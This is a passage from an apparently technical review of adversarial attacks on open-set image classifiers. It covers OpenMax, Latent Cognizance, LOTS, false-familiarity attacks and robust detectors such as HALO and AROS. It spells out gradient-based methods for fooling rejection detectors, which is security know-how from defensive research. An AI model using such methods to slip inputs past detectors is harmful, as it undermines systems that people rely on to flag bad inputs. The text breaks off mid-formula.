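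For fooling images alone, Latent Cognizance had the better trade-off. In the third mix, it rejected 52.1% of the known photographs and accepted no fooling images. OpenMax rejected almost the same share in the second mix, 51.8%, but accepted 1,090 fooling images. Latent Cognizance was also much faster, taking less than a ten-thousandth of a second per image. OpenMax took about one second per image, plus about eleven hours beforehand to fit its class models.

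Neither detector has an impressive overall accuracy, measured as the share of all images it correctly accepted or rejected. In the first mix, accepting everything would be right for 62.4% of the images, while OpenMax was right for 61.6% and Latent Cognizance for 71.2%. In the last mix, rejecting everything would be right for 71.1%, while OpenMax was right for 70.9% and Latent Cognizance for 71.2%. (Katanyukul and Nakjai report 61.2% for Latent Cognizance in the third mix, but their own counts give 69.1%.) The detectors' success with fooling images has little effect on these totals because photographs of known and unknown classes far outnumber fooling images.

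The experiment also lacks two simple comparisons. A threshold on softmax confidence would presumably have failed, since every fooling image had more than 90% confidence. A threshold on the highest logit should do almost exactly as well on fooling images as the exponential score does. If so, the success of Latent Cognizance is weak evidence for its theory. It would show only that AlexNet's top logit tends to be lower for these fooling images than for photographs it classifies correctly.

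### Results with photographs as the base

For the adversarial images, Katanyukul and Nakjai changed the measure to the area under the precision-recall curve, with adversarial images as positives and ordinary photographs of known classes as negatives. They calculated it once with all 50,000 photographs and once with only those that AlexNet labelled correctly.

| Ordinary photographs in the test | OpenMax | Exponential | Cubic | Share of positives |
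|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 0.379 | 0.423 | 0.458 | 0.231 |
| Correctly classified only | 0.635 | 0.741 | 0.719 | 0.344 |

The chance level is the share of positives, which is 15,000 out of 65,000 in the first row and 15,000 out of about 43,550 in the second, assuming 28,550 photographs were classified correctly.

Katanyukul and Nakjai conclude from the small areas in the first row that none of the three methods detects adversarial images effectively, but that the second row may show some potential. Their conclusion about the first row seems right, because an area of 0.423 means that, averaged over all levels of recall, more than half of the flagged images were ordinary photographs.

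Part of the improvement in the second row is an effect of the mix. Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, gives the formula that separates the two. If a detector flags a share TPR of the positives and a share FPR of the negatives, and r is the number of positives per negative, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{TPR} + \text{FPR}/r}$$

Dropping the misclassified photographs raises r from 0.30 to about 0.53. Where the precision was 0.423, this change would raise it to 0.56 with no change in the detector's performance. The curve of new precision against old bends downwards, so applying the same calculation to the whole area gives an upper limit. The change of mix can therefore by itself raise the area to at most 0.56 for the exponential version, 0.60 for the cubic one and 0.52 for OpenMax.

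The reported areas are well above these limits, so roughly half of each gain must have another cause. The photographs that AlexNet misclassified were evidently harder to tell from adversarial images than the ones it classified correctly. Neither misclassified photographs nor adversarial images tend to look like typical, confidently recognised photographs, and the detectors confuse the two.

The random detector's area of 0.317 is also a problem, because it is well above the expected 0.231. The method used to join the points on the curve could be responsible. *On the Null Distribution of the Precision and Recall Curve* derives the expected area for random selection separately for different methods. If the first measured point lies at a recall of 0.224, a straight line joins it to the usual starting point (a precision of 1 at a recall of 0), and precision is 0.231 everywhere else, the area is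 0.317. Katanyukul and Nakjai don't explain how they computed their area, so this is only one possibility.

If the same method inflated the other areas, the fair baseline is 0.317, and OpenMax beat it by just 0.062. The second row has no random result, so the baseline there could also be higher than 0.344.

Bendale and Boult predicted that OpenMax would reject most adversarial images if the original and target classes were a random pair. Katanyukul and Nakjai came close to that condition by drawing the base photographs at random, and OpenMax had the lowest area of the three methods. This doesn't refute the prediction, because a detector can reject most adversarial images and still have low precision if it also rejects many ordinary photographs. OpenMax rejected about half of the ordinary photographs at its chosen thresholds. If it rejected 80% of the adversarial images and 51% of the photographs,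 for example, its precision would be 0.32, which is too low for the rejections to be of much use.

### How far the two results can be compared

The two tables use different measures for fooling images and adversarial images. They give rejection counts at a few thresholds for fooling images, and an area that covers every threshold for adversarial images. Katanyukul and Nakjai plot the exponential scores of known, adversarial and fooling images side by side, but they don't state how many adversarial images their thresholds would have rejected.

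The published numbers don't strictly rule out equal rejection rates for fooling and adversarial images. In the first mix, exponential Latent Cognizance rejected 14,354 fooling images and 13,901 known photographs. If all of those photographs had lower scores than the fooling images, the fooling images would have a precision-recall area of only about 0.32, despite a rejection rate of 96%. Adversarial images, whose area was 0.423, could therefore in principle have had the same rejection rate at the same threshold. That ordering is extreme and probably not the real one, but it shows that the area is a poor guide to the rejection rate at a particular threshold.

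The missing comparison would have been easy to make. Both sets contain 15,000 images and the known photographs are the same, so areas computed the same way would have had the same chance level. Rejection rates for the adversarial images at the four thresholds would also have allowed a comparison.

The results on the adversarial images, unlike those on the fooling images, may depend on the size of the perturbation, which Katanyukul and Nakjai neither limited nor reported. They checked the images by eye, so the photographs presumably still showed their original subject. But a viewer could easily overlook a perturbation several times larger than the smallest one that fools the classifier, and the larger one might produce quite different logits. A detector's results on these images may therefore not hold for images made by a search that keeps the change as small as possible.

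Even so, the direct reading of the experiment is probably correct. Katanyukul and Nakjai cautioned that success with fooling images might not carry over to adversarial images, which they regard as quite different. They ran the second test to check, and all three detectors had trouble separating adversarial images from the full set of photographs. The experiment does not establish how large the difference is or whether it holds beyond AlexNet, a network from 2012.

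### Why noise may be easier to reject

Katanyukul and Nakjai suggest that a base of random noise "may give away too much clue", but they don't say what the clue is. A plausible explanation is that the search can reach 90% from noise with a lower target-class logit than it needs from a photograph. This would affect the exponential score, which depends almost entirely on that logit for these images.

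Suppose AlexNet gives noise logits near 0 for all 1,000 classes. The target class then needs a logit of about 9.1 to reach 90% softmax confidence. Now suppose the search starts from a hammerhead photograph with a logit of 15 for "hammerhead" and much lower logits for every other class. If the search doesn't change the hammerhead logit, the target needs a logit of 17.2 to reach 90%. The sum of the exponentials of the logits is about 3,300 times larger for the altered photograph than for the altered noise. A threshold between the two sums would reject the fooling image and accept the adversarial one, although both have 90% softmax confidence.

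These numbers are invented. The search can also lower the hammerhead logit instead of raising the target's. If it lowers the hammerhead logit to 5, the target's logit needs to reach only 7.2, and the altered photograph has the lower sum of the two.

Attacks appear to differ in whether they raise or lower the logits. *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection* (2019) found that adversarial images of MNIST digits had lower logits on average than correctly classified digits. It suggests that lowering the other classes' logits may be easier than raising the target's. *Defending Adversarial Attacks by Correcting logits* (2019) found the opposite on the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, where PGD, an attack that takes repeated small gradient steps, raised the average logit over the 1,000 classes in most cases. The average logit doesn't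 determine the highest one, so neither result directly predicts the exponential score. But together they suggest that a detector based on the level of the logits may do well against one attack and badly against another.

In Katanyukul and Nakjai's test, the adversarial images must have scored somewhat lower than correctly classified photographs, because the areas in the second row are far above chance. The search therefore probably worked partly by lowering the original class's logit. Reporting the target and original logits before and after the search would have shown whether it did.

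Testing at a single target confidence is a more serious limit for Latent Cognizance than for most detectors. Raising α from 0.9 to 0.9999 adds 7.0 to the required lead. If half of that came from a higher target logit, the exponential sum would grow about 30-fold, and a fooling image that the detector had rejected at 90% might pass. OpenMax might instead become more likely to reject the image, because the larger lead might take it further from its class's mean activation vector. These are predictions from the formulas. Katanyukul and Nakjai could not have seen such an effect because they fixed α at 0.9.

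They also did not try a detector-aware attack. Such an attack on exponential Latent Cognizance would need little change to the search, which already has access to the target class's logit and could continue until that logit is as high as in a typical photograph. An image would also need plausible scores for related classes to pass OpenMax. The table's zero for accepted fooling images comes from a search that stopped at 90% confidence and was not designed to raise the sum, so it is not evidence that Latent Cognizance is more secure than OpenMax.

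### Flagging mistakes instead of unknown images

Katanyukul and Nakjai found that the exponential scores of known and unknown photographs overlapped heavily, but separated well when they kept only the known photographs that AlexNet had labelled correctly. They suggest that the real difficulty may be telling hard known images from unknown ones. If so, the score is better suited to flagging labels likely to be wrong, for whatever reason, than to deciding whether an image belongs to a known class.

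The counts for known photographs support this. AlexNet would have mislabelled about 71% of the 13,901 known photographs that Latent Cognizance rejected in the first mix, compared with 43% of all the validation photographs. The hand-sign experiment also supports it. When Nakjai and Katanyukul counted wrongly labelled signs as positives along with the meaningless postures, the exponential version had an area of 0.930 and the highest logit had an area of 0.934.

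Removing the misclassified photographs also raised the overall score in the first mix from 0.578 to 0.783 for the exponential version and from 0.553 to 0.758 for OpenMax. Part of this rise is automatic, because the overall score includes AlexNet's accuracy on known classes. The score of plain AlexNet, which rejects nothing, also rose, from 0.253 to 0.415, so the increases are weaker support than they seem.

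Flagging mistakes is a different task from open-set recognition. Boult et al. warn against treating uncertain inputs as unknown, and a mislabelled photograph of a hammerhead still shows a known class. But the distinction may not matter to someone who only wants to know which labels to check by hand, since misclassified photographs and adversarial images both carry wrong labels. The precision-recall test in the first row penalised the detectors for flagging misclassified photographs. If these also counted as positives, there would be about 36,450 positives among the 65,000 images, and the chance level would be 0.56. Katanyukul and Nakjai report no area for that version of the test, which would show how well the score flags errors when some are caused deliberately.

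## Attacks that imitate OpenMax's class models

The images in the tests so far came from searches that ignored OpenMax. In *Adversarial Robustness*, Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017) built an attack that steers an image's logits towards OpenMax's model of the target class. OpenMax gave the resulting images the target label in about 98% of attempts, as often as plain softmax did. Boult had also co-designed OpenMax.

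### Steering all the logits at once

The attack is called LOTS, short for logits optimized targeting system. The attacker first chooses a vector v with one number per class. LOTS then changes the image x so that its logits a(x) move towards v, using the gradient of half the squared distance between them:

$$g = \nabla_x \, \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert v - a(x) \rVert^2, \qquad x \leftarrow x - \frac{g}{\max |g|}$$

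LOTS divides by the largest entry of g, so the pixel value that matters most changes by one brightness step and the others by less. *FAME* (2026), which still uses the method, contrasts this with the fast gradient sign attack, which ignores differences in gradient size between pixels. After each step, LOTS rounds a copy of the image to whole brightness values and runs the classifier on it. The search succeeds as soon as the classifier ranks the target class first, and fails if that has not happened after 500 steps. In related work on face recognition, *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (Rozsa, Günther and Boult, 2016) had found that longer searches made highly visible changes.

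In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015) had already made a network's internal representation of one image resemble that of another, but they used a much slower optimiser.

Rozsa and colleagues compared two choices of v. The first is an extreme vector, with 100 for the target class and −100 for every other class. Using it resembles an ordinary attack, which raises one score and lowers the rest. The second is the target's mean activation vector, which OpenMax uses to judge whether an image fits the class.

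The four invented classes from earlier (hammerhead, great white, tiger shark and baseball) show the difference. A hammerhead photograph has logits (14, 11, 11, 2), and the mean for "baseball" is (1, 1, 0, 16). The photograph's logits minus the baseball mean are (13, 10, 11, −14), so LOTS lowers the three shark scores and raises the baseball score. This removes the high shark scores that Bendale and Boult expected to reveal such an image as adversarial.

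### Twelve images and a thousand targets

The experiment used two versions of GoogLeNet, one with its usual softmax and one with OpenMax. The twelve base images were eight ImageNet photographs that both versions classified correctly, two evolved patterns from Nguyen and colleagues, and two images of uniform random noise. Before the attack, OpenMax rejected both patterns and both noise images, while softmax gave them labels such as "coral reef" and "velvet".

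Rozsa and colleagues tried to alter each photograph so that it would be classified as each of the 999 wrong classes. For each pattern and noise image, they targeted all 1,000 classes when attacking OpenMax, and the 999 classes other than the image's current label when attacking softmax. The table gives the percentage of targets reached.

| Base image | Softmax, extreme vector | Softmax, class mean | OpenMax, extreme vector | OpenMax, class mean |
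|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bee | 100.0 | 100.0 | 82.3 | 100.0 |
| Guitar | 100.0 | 100.0 | 89.2 | 100.0 |
| Hummingbird | 100.0 | 99.9 | 80.8 | 99.7 |
| Marmot | 100.0 | 99.3 | 64.5 | 99.5 |
| Spider web | 100.0 | 99.9 | 82.0 | 99.9 |
| Stingray | 100.0 | 99.7 | 83.4 | 99.8 |
| Submarine | 99.3 | 96.9 | 76.7 | 97.2 |
| Wine bottle | 100.0 | 99.8 | 91.0 | 99.8 |
| Pattern 1 | 99.9 | 97.9 | 81.8 | 98.2 |
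| Pattern 2 | 99.6 | 95.0 | 72.9 | 94.7 |
| Noise 1 | 99.9 | 96.1 | 79.3 | 95.6 |
| Noise 2 | 99.0 | 95.0 | 75.3 | 95.1 |

OpenMax blocked about a fifth of the attacks that used the extreme vector, while softmax blocked almost none. OpenMax had no advantage against attacks that used the class mean, which had an average success rate of 98.3% over the twelve images against both OpenMax and softmax.

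An attack can fail without the classifier rejecting the image. After 500 steps, the image may still have its original label, or it may have another label that isn't the target. Softmax cannot reject inputs, but 4% to 5% of the class-mean attacks on it that started from noise still failed. Some targets may be hard to reach. In the face-recognition experiment, attacks on an ordinary classifier failed for 41 to 45 of about 2,620 identities, and these were largely the same identities whichever face the search started from.

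### Why the extreme vector often worked

The attack succeeds against OpenMax four times out of five, even though the extreme vector looks nothing like the logits of a real photograph. The stopping rule probably explains much of this. LOTS checked OpenMax's output after every step and stopped the first time OpenMax accepted the target label, so the logits had to pass at only one step.

If the logits of the hammerhead photograph move in a straight line towards the extreme vector for "baseball", (−100, −100, −100, 100), their distance from the baseball mean falls and then rises. The distance starts at 24.2 and is down to 9.6 after 7% of the way, when "baseball" has the highest logit. It reaches its minimum of about 4.1 at 11% and is back up to 20 by 20%. OpenMax may accept the image while the logits are passing near the mean. A search aimed at the mean itself keeps getting closer, so it does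 not depend on stopping at the right moment.

OpenMax's formula would accept even the extreme vector, because it handles negative logits badly. The target's logit of 100 would shrink to 10, but the score for "unknown" would fall to −270. Real searches are unlikely to reach that vector, since GoogLeNet would have to give 999 classes a logit of −100. The failed attempts may have gone past the class mean without producing logits extreme enough to exploit the formula. Rozsa and colleagues do not report the final logits, which would show whether this happened.

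### How much the images changed

LOTS sets no limit on the size of the perturbation, so the success rates mean little for photographs unless the changes stay small. Rozsa and colleagues measured the size of the changes with the perceptual adversarial similarity score (PASS), introduced in *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation* (Rozsa, Rudd and Boult, 2016). PASS first aligns the original and perturbed images, so that a slight shift or rotation does not count as a difference. It then compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows and averages the results into a score, which is 1 for identical images.

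For the class-mean attack on OpenMax, the photographs had average scores between 0.991 and 0.997. The first pattern averaged 0.951, the second 0.993 and both noise images 0.999. This does not mean that the noise needed the smallest changes. Leaving out small constants, if a perturbation keeps the average brightness of a window and is unrelated to its content, the window's score is

$$\frac{2\sigma_x^2}{2\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_r^2}$$

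where $\sigma_x$ is the standard deviation of the pixel values in the original window and $\sigma_r$ that of the perturbation. A perturbation with a standard deviation of 3 brightness steps scores 0.998 in a noisy window with a standard deviation of 50, but only 0.85 in a smooth one with a standard deviation of 5. Noise hides the change. For images that start from noise, similarity to the base is also the less important question, since what matters is whether the result has come to look like the target class. A score of 0.999 suggests that it has not.

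Two paired t-tests compared PASS on softmax and OpenMax, with one pair for each combination of base image and target. A failed attack counted as 0, and an image whose label was already the target counted as 1. The difference was significant with the extreme vector (p < 0.00001) but not with the class mean (p = 0.741).

Nearly all successful attacks scored close to 1 and failures scored 0, so these tests mostly compare success rates. A high p-value does not prove that two systems are equally vulnerable, and the test treats about 12,000 pairs as independent although they come from only twelve images. The matching averages of 98.3% are more persuasive, as is the fact that the two versions never differ by more than 0.3 percentage points on any photograph.

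### Low confidence and a missing threshold

The experiment's most important weakness is that Rozsa and colleagues counted an attack as successful if OpenMax ranked the target class first, at any confidence. In their example of the class-mean attack, OpenMax originally classified an image of a stingray correctly with 92.2% confidence. After an imperceptible change, it labelled the image "goldfish" with only 28.9% confidence. Across all twelve base images, confidence in "goldfish" ranged from 6.2% to 36.7%.

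These figures are low because of the stopping rule, not because OpenMax resisted the attack. The same attack on softmax produced a stingray labelled "goldfish" with only 26.9% confidence. Still, most of the altered noise and patterns in this experiment are probably not fooling images in the strict sense, which requires high confidence.

Rozsa and colleagues also left out OpenMax's final threshold θ and took the most probable class. Bendale and Boult had accepted one crop of a photograph at a confidence of 21%, so their threshold was at most 21%. A threshold of 20% would have rejected seven of the twelve "goldfish" images, including the two that started from noise. It would also have rejected the unaltered photograph of the bee, which OpenMax classified correctly with 15.5% confidence.

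The reported success rates therefore overstate how often these images would get past the complete system. But an attacker who knew about the threshold could continue the search, and this should usually work when the target is the class mean. As the logits approach the mean, the outlier probability for the target class falls to zero, and the confidence should approach that of a typical photograph of the class. The perturbation would have to grow, and the experiment does not show by how much.

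In the face-recognition experiment, the system accepted a face if its features were close enough to the average features of the claimed person. Rozsa and colleagues set the distance limit so that one in 1,000 ordinary comparisons between different people would pass. Starting from twelve faces, LOTS got within that limit for all of the roughly 2,620 identities in 500 steps or fewer, with mostly imperceptible changes. A fixed limit on the distance to a class average therefore did not stop LOTS in that experiment, although the system used a different network from OpenMax's and had no competing score for "unknown".

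Two further differences may have made OpenMax easier to attack. Rozsa and colleagues used only the central crop of each picture instead of averaging over ten crops. With averaging, an altered image would have to fool most of the crops to succeed. They also used only a few hand-picked photographs, although the results ranged only from 97.2% to 100%, which suggests that other photographs would have given similar results.

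### Noise loses most of its disadvantage

Katanyukul and Nakjai had found that OpenMax accepted at most 8.8% of fooling images made from noise. In the class-mean attack, OpenMax gave the target label to about 95% of the images made from noise and 99.5% of those made from photographs. Starting from noise therefore lowers the success rate only slightly when the search takes OpenMax into account.

Imitating the class mean does not fully explain this result. Even with the extreme vector, 77% of the attacks that started from noise succeeded, compared with 81% of those that started from photographs. Both searches checked OpenMax's output after every step, while Katanyukul and Nakjai's search did not use OpenMax. The two experiments also used different networks, and only Katanyukul and Nakjai applied a rejection threshold. Running LOTS on AlexNet with the same thresholds would distinguish between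 these explanations.

The remaining gap of about four points is no smaller with the class mean than with the extreme vector. The gap is almost the same on softmax, where the class-mean attack reached 96% of targets from noise and 99% from photographs. It therefore seems to reflect how easily the search can move the logits from each starting point, rather than any ability of OpenMax to recognise noise.

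### The other 999 scores

Bendale and Boult expected that the need to match "the relative scores for the 999 other classes" would significantly reduce the space of deceptive images. Even if it does, those images are not necessarily hard to find. GoogLeNet takes 150,528 pixel values as input and outputs only 1,000 logits, so a search can adjust about 150 pixel values for every score it needs to control. The gradient shows how to change all the pixels together, so matching 1,000 scores takes the same kind of calculation as raising one.

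The experiment is also evidence against their hope that such an image would look like its target class to people, but does not refute it. OpenMax labelled a picture "goldfish" although it plainly still showed a stingray. However, the search had stopped as soon as "goldfish" ranked first, probably well before the other 999 scores matched those of a real goldfish. The result shows that OpenMax does not require a close match. Testing the hope would require continuing the search until the logits were as close to the goldfish mean as those of ordinary goldfish photographs, then having people judge the resulting images.

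Rozsa and colleagues suspect that an attacker would not need OpenMax's stored means, because averaging the logits of a few correctly classified photographs should work about as well, but they did not test this. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, later did something similar against a different detector, which checks how an image's logits change when noise is added. They averaged the logits of validation images and altered other images so that their logits matched these averages, changing no pixel value by more than about 3% of its range. The detector had caught more than 98% of ordinary adversarial images at three of four noise levels, with 5% false alarms, but it caught at most 2.2% of the imitations at any level.

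In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences. They describe imitating the internal representation of a real image from another class as an effective way to evade many detectors. Bendale and Boult had suggested giving each class several means, to cover different views of an object. That might help OpenMax accept more real photographs, but it would probably not stop LOTS, because the attack could target whichever mean was easiest to reach.

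Restricting how the network turns pixels into logits may be more promising, since OpenMax's theorem limits open space risk only among the logits. *Improved Adversarial Robustness by Reducing Open Space Risk via Tent Activations* (2019) replaces the usual activation functions with ones that bound this risk. On MNIST, the modified network classified 91.8% of adversarial images correctly, averaged over six attacks, compared with 76.8% for adversarial training. Those attacks targeted the classifier's label on small images of digits, so it is unclear whether tent activations would protect OpenMax on photographs.

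## Perturbations that make unknown images look familiar

LOTS steered all of an image's logits because OpenMax uses all of them. Many newer open-set classifiers decide whether to reject an image from a single number, so an attacker has fewer values to match. Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues (2025), in *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks*, measured how far small perturbations can raise or lower that number.

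### Rejection by a single score

The two usual choices are the maximum softmax probability and the maximum logit:

$$S_{\text{prob}}(x) = \max_k p_k(x), \qquad S_{\text{logit}}(x) = \max_k a_k(x)$$

The system rejects an image if its score is below a threshold θ. The two rules can disagree. For example, the earlier images with logits (9, 0, 0) and (2, −7, −7) have the same maximum probability, 0.9998, but their maximum logits are 9 and 2. Enevoldsen and colleagues cite earlier findings that, on an accurate classifier, these simple rules do about as well as methods designed for open-set recognition.

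A false familiarity attack perturbs an unknown image to raise its score until the system accepts it. A false novelty attack perturbs a known image to lower its score until the system rejects it. Dietterich and Guyer predicted that false familiarity would be "very easy", because one high logit is enough. False novelty should be harder, since every logit has to be low. If the logits are 8, 7 and 7, lowering only the first to 2 still leaves a maximum of 7.

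The simplest attack takes one step:

$$x' = x \pm \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x)\big)$$

Here ε is the largest change to any pixel value, and L is the quantity the attacker wants to raise (plus sign) or lower (minus sign). For false familiarity, Enevoldsen and colleagues tried three quantities as L: the maximum logit, the Euclidean length of the logit vector, and the logarithm of the maximum probability. For false novelty, they replaced the last of these with the sum of the exponentials of the logits, which keeps falling when logits become negative.

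That sum is also the exponential Latent Cognizance score, so an attack that raises the maximum logit far enough will defeat Latent Cognizance too.

### Attacks on TinyImageNet

TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs from 200 ImageNet classes. Enevoldsen and colleagues used 20 classes as known and the other 180 as unknown. Their classifier, a light version of the VGG convolutional network, had an average accuracy of 84.2% on the known classes over five ways of splitting the data. They attacked the maximum-logit rule on the first split, where it had an area under the ROC curve of 83% on unaltered photographs. (ROC areas are in per cent from here on.)

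An informed attacker knows whether each photograph shows a known or an unknown class, and uses this to raise the scores of unknown images or lower those of known ones. The table gives the ROC area after each informed attack. The many-step version of the attack adapts the step size separately for every pixel value.

| Attack | One step | Many steps |
|---|---|---|
| False familiarity (unknown images altered) | 12 (ε = 0.07) | 1 (ε = 0.07) |
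| False novelty (known images altered) | 34 (ε = 0.04) | 6 (ε = 0.07) |

An area of 1% means an altered unknown photograph scores higher than a known one in 99% of pairs. The benefit of using many steps is less clear for false novelty, because the many-step attack also had a larger ε. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.07 is about 18 brightness steps, more than twice the limit in most later experiments.

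An uninformed attacker doesn't know which photographs are unknown and applies the same attack to every photograph. In this setting, the false novelty attack damaged the ranking more than the false familiarity attack did. The false familiarity attack raised the median maximum logit above the 99th percentile of the original scores, but the scores of known and unknown images rose together and mostly kept their order. The false novelty attack never pushed the median below the 1st percentile, but it lowered the scores of known images more than those of unknown ones. With ε at about 0.3, a perturbation people can easily see, it reduced the area under the ROC curve to roughly 50%.

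Enevoldsen and colleagues conclude that false familiarity attacks work well only for an informed attacker. That is true when success is measured by ROC area, which depends only on how the scores rank the images, but a system in use has a fixed threshold. Suppose two known images score 12 and 10, two unknown images score 9 and 7, and the threshold is 9.5. Adding 10 to every score leaves the ROC area at 100%, but the system now accepts all four images. In the experiment, more than half of the altered images scored higher than nearly all the originals, so a system with almost any sensible threshold would have accepted them.

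The informed setting also seems more realistic for false familiarity, because someone who wants a classifier for cats and dogs to accept a fox will normally know that the picture shows a fox. The experiment covers only one dataset, one network and one of the two rules, but later tests of the maximum softmax probability gave much the same result.

### Between a fooling image and an adversarial image

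A photograph of an unknown class with a small perturbation shares features with both of the main kinds of deceptive image:

| | Fooling image | Altered unknown photograph | Adversarial image of a known class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base image | Noise | Photograph of an unknown class | Photograph of a known class |
| Size of the change | Any | Small | Small |
| What people see | No object of the target class | The unknown object | The original object |
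| Right answer | "Unknown" | "Unknown" | The original class |

Rejecting the altered fox is enough, as it is for a fooling image. But the fox is a natural photograph, and its logits may resemble a dog's even before it is altered. On TinyImageNet, 17% of pairs were in the wrong order before any attack.

The attacker also has an easier task than in the experiments of Katanyukul and Nakjai, who required a particular target class at 90% confidence, because any known class is enough to make an unknown image look familiar. But the attacker has to keep the change to the image small, a constraint that doesn't apply when starting from noise. A detector could therefore do better or worse on altered images of foxes than on fooling images.

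### Defences trained on known classes

In *Open-set Adversarial Defense*, Shao, Perera and colleagues (2020) asked whether training a network to resist perturbed images of known classes also protects its ability to reject unknown ones. They trained networks on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, treated the other four as unknown, and used OpenMax for rejection. On an ordinary network, a one-step attack cut accuracy on known classes from 96.0% to 31.8%. It also cut the area under the ROC curve for detecting unknown classes from 81.2% to 51.5%, which is close to chance.

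Shao and colleagues' own network has four parts. An encoder turns the picture into features, and denoising layers inside it replace each feature with a weighted average of similar features elsewhere in the picture. A classifier assigns the known classes, a decoder reconstructs the clean picture from the features of the altered one, and a fourth part predicts whether the picture has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The training loss is the sum of the errors on these three tasks, all measured on altered images of known classes. They expected the reconstruction and rotation tasks to force the features to describe the whole object instead of only what separates the known classes.

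The complete network had an accuracy of 88.2% and an area under the ROC curve of 79.1% under the one-step attack. A five-step attack lowered these to 74.2% and 70.6%. Under the same five-step attack, the area under the curve was 71.6% on house numbers and only 58.2% on TinyImageNet.

The parts differ a great deal in how much they contribute. The following CIFAR-10 figures appear to come from the five-step attack:

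| Network | Images | ROC area | Accuracy on known classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Unaltered | 83.7 | 92.7 |
| Ordinary | Altered | 45.9 | 8.6 |
| Adversarial training only | Altered | 66.1 | 69.9 |
| With denoising layers | Altered | 68.5 | 70.4 |
| Complete | Altered | 69.6 | 72.8 |

Adversarial training alone recovered 73% of the lost accuracy but only 53% of the lost ROC area. This supports Shao and colleagues' claim that defences trained on known classes do not generalise well to unknown ones, although they do generalise partly. Adversarial training also accounts for 20.2 of the 23.7 points that the complete network gained in ROC area, and the three additions together contributed the other 3.5.

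The attack was a poor test of rejection. Shao and colleagues perturbed each unknown image to move it away from the class the network had predicted. This at first lowers the top score, which if anything makes the image easier to reject.

### Attacks aimed at the detector

*Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test with attacks aimed directly at the detector's score. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, or eight brightness steps, while some earlier work had allowed only one step. The known images came from CIFAR-10 and the unknown ones from eight other datasets.

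When Shao and colleagues altered known images to change their network's predicted label, the network had an area under the ROC curve of 81.3%. When they altered known images to change the detector's score instead, the area was 54.4%. It fell to 25.1% when they altered both known and unknown images. This setting is the hardest because the known images' scores go down while the unknown images' scores go up, which in effect doubles the allowed change.

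Almost every earlier defence did worse than guessing in that setting, as did detectors with excellent results on unaltered photographs. A vision transformer with the maximum-softmax rule fell from 97.5% to 0.2%. Altering only the unknown images brought it to 17.2%, and altering only the known ones brought it to 44.8%, so making unknown images look familiar was again easier than making known images look unfamiliar.

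On the same transformer, the order was reversed for a rule based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class average. Altering known images lowered the area under the ROC curve to 13.6%, while altering unknown images lowered it to 49.5%. Pushing an image away from all the class averages is presumably easier than bringing it close to one. The familiarity argument of Dietterich and Guyer therefore applies to rules that rely on a single high score, but not to every rejection rule.

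Azizmalayeri and colleagues also built a detector, ATD, which trains a separate network to distinguish known from unknown inputs using features from an adversarially trained classifier. The training data are altered known images, altered photographs of food as examples of unknown images, and artificial features from a generator. ATD's area under the ROC curve was 94.3% on unaltered images. When both known and unknown images were altered, it was 69.3%, compared with 41.5% for the best earlier defence.

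Two later groups got much lower figures for ATD when the unknown images came from CIFAR-100, a set of similar small photographs in 100 other classes. With both known and unknown images altered, one group reported 35.0% and the other 37.1%. The earlier average of 69.3% included datasets such as MNIST, whose handwritten digits look nothing like CIFAR-10's photographs. On MNIST alone, ATD still reached 95.5% in one of the later tests.

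### Results from 2024 to 2026

The 35.0% comes from *HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025), which trains a classifier on both known images and a collection of unrelated photographs. The classifier learns to label the known images correctly and to spread its probabilities evenly over the classes for the unrelated ones. Training also penalizes changes in the output when an attack alters either kind of image.

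Lyons Keenan and colleagues justify training on both kinds of altered image with a two-dimensional toy example. A network trained against perturbations of known points resisted false novelty but not false familiarity, and training on altered unknown points had the opposite effect. Their results on photographs match this pattern less closely. TRADES, which trains against perturbations of known images, had nearly the same area whether they altered the known images (57.3%) or the unknown ones from CIFAR-100 (58.6%). It even beat ALOE, a newer method that trains on altered images of both kinds. Robustness learned on known classes therefore carried over to unknown photographs, though at a low level.

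Training on unknown photographs without perturbations gave no protection against attack. The area under the curve for a network trained this way fell from 90.6% on unaltered images to 0.2% when an attack altered the unknown ones.

*Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (Mirzaei and Mathis, 2024) reports the highest scores. Its detector, AROS, starts with an adversarially trained classifier and samples artificial "unknown" features from regions where known features are rare. It then passes all features through a layer that moves them toward resting points according to a differential equation, dz/dt = h(z). Training gives known and unknown features separate resting points and makes these points stable, so that small displacements shrink toward zero. If dz/dt = −2z, for example, a displacement of 0.5 shrinks to 0.07 after one unit of time.

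This stability is local, so it does not cover displacements large enough to carry a feature towards the other resting point, and a tiny change in pixels can cause a large change in features. The evidence for AROS is therefore mainly experimental. With CIFAR-10 as known and CIFAR-100 as unknown, its area under the ROC curve was 80.1% after a 1,000-step attack on both sets. It was 78.9% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and 76.4% under an adaptive version of AutoAttack. Without the stability terms in the training loss, the area was 17.6%.

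Mirzaei and Mathis also tested older rejection rules on several networks. Under attack, the choice of network mattered much more than the choice between OpenMax and the maximum-softmax rule. On the same pair of datasets, OpenMax had an area of 0.0% under attack with an ordinary network, 27.8% with an adversarially trained one, and 65.3% with an earlier network built for stability. The maximum-softmax rule had areas of 0.0%, 16.0% and 61.9% with the same three networks.

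Both HALO and AROS require new training. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, tried to protect classifiers that already exist. Their method, ROSS, makes 25 copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and computes an ordinary familiarity score for every copy. From the median m of these scores and their typical deviation from it, d, it calculates

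$$S = \min(q, m) + \max(0, m - q)\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{d}\right)$$
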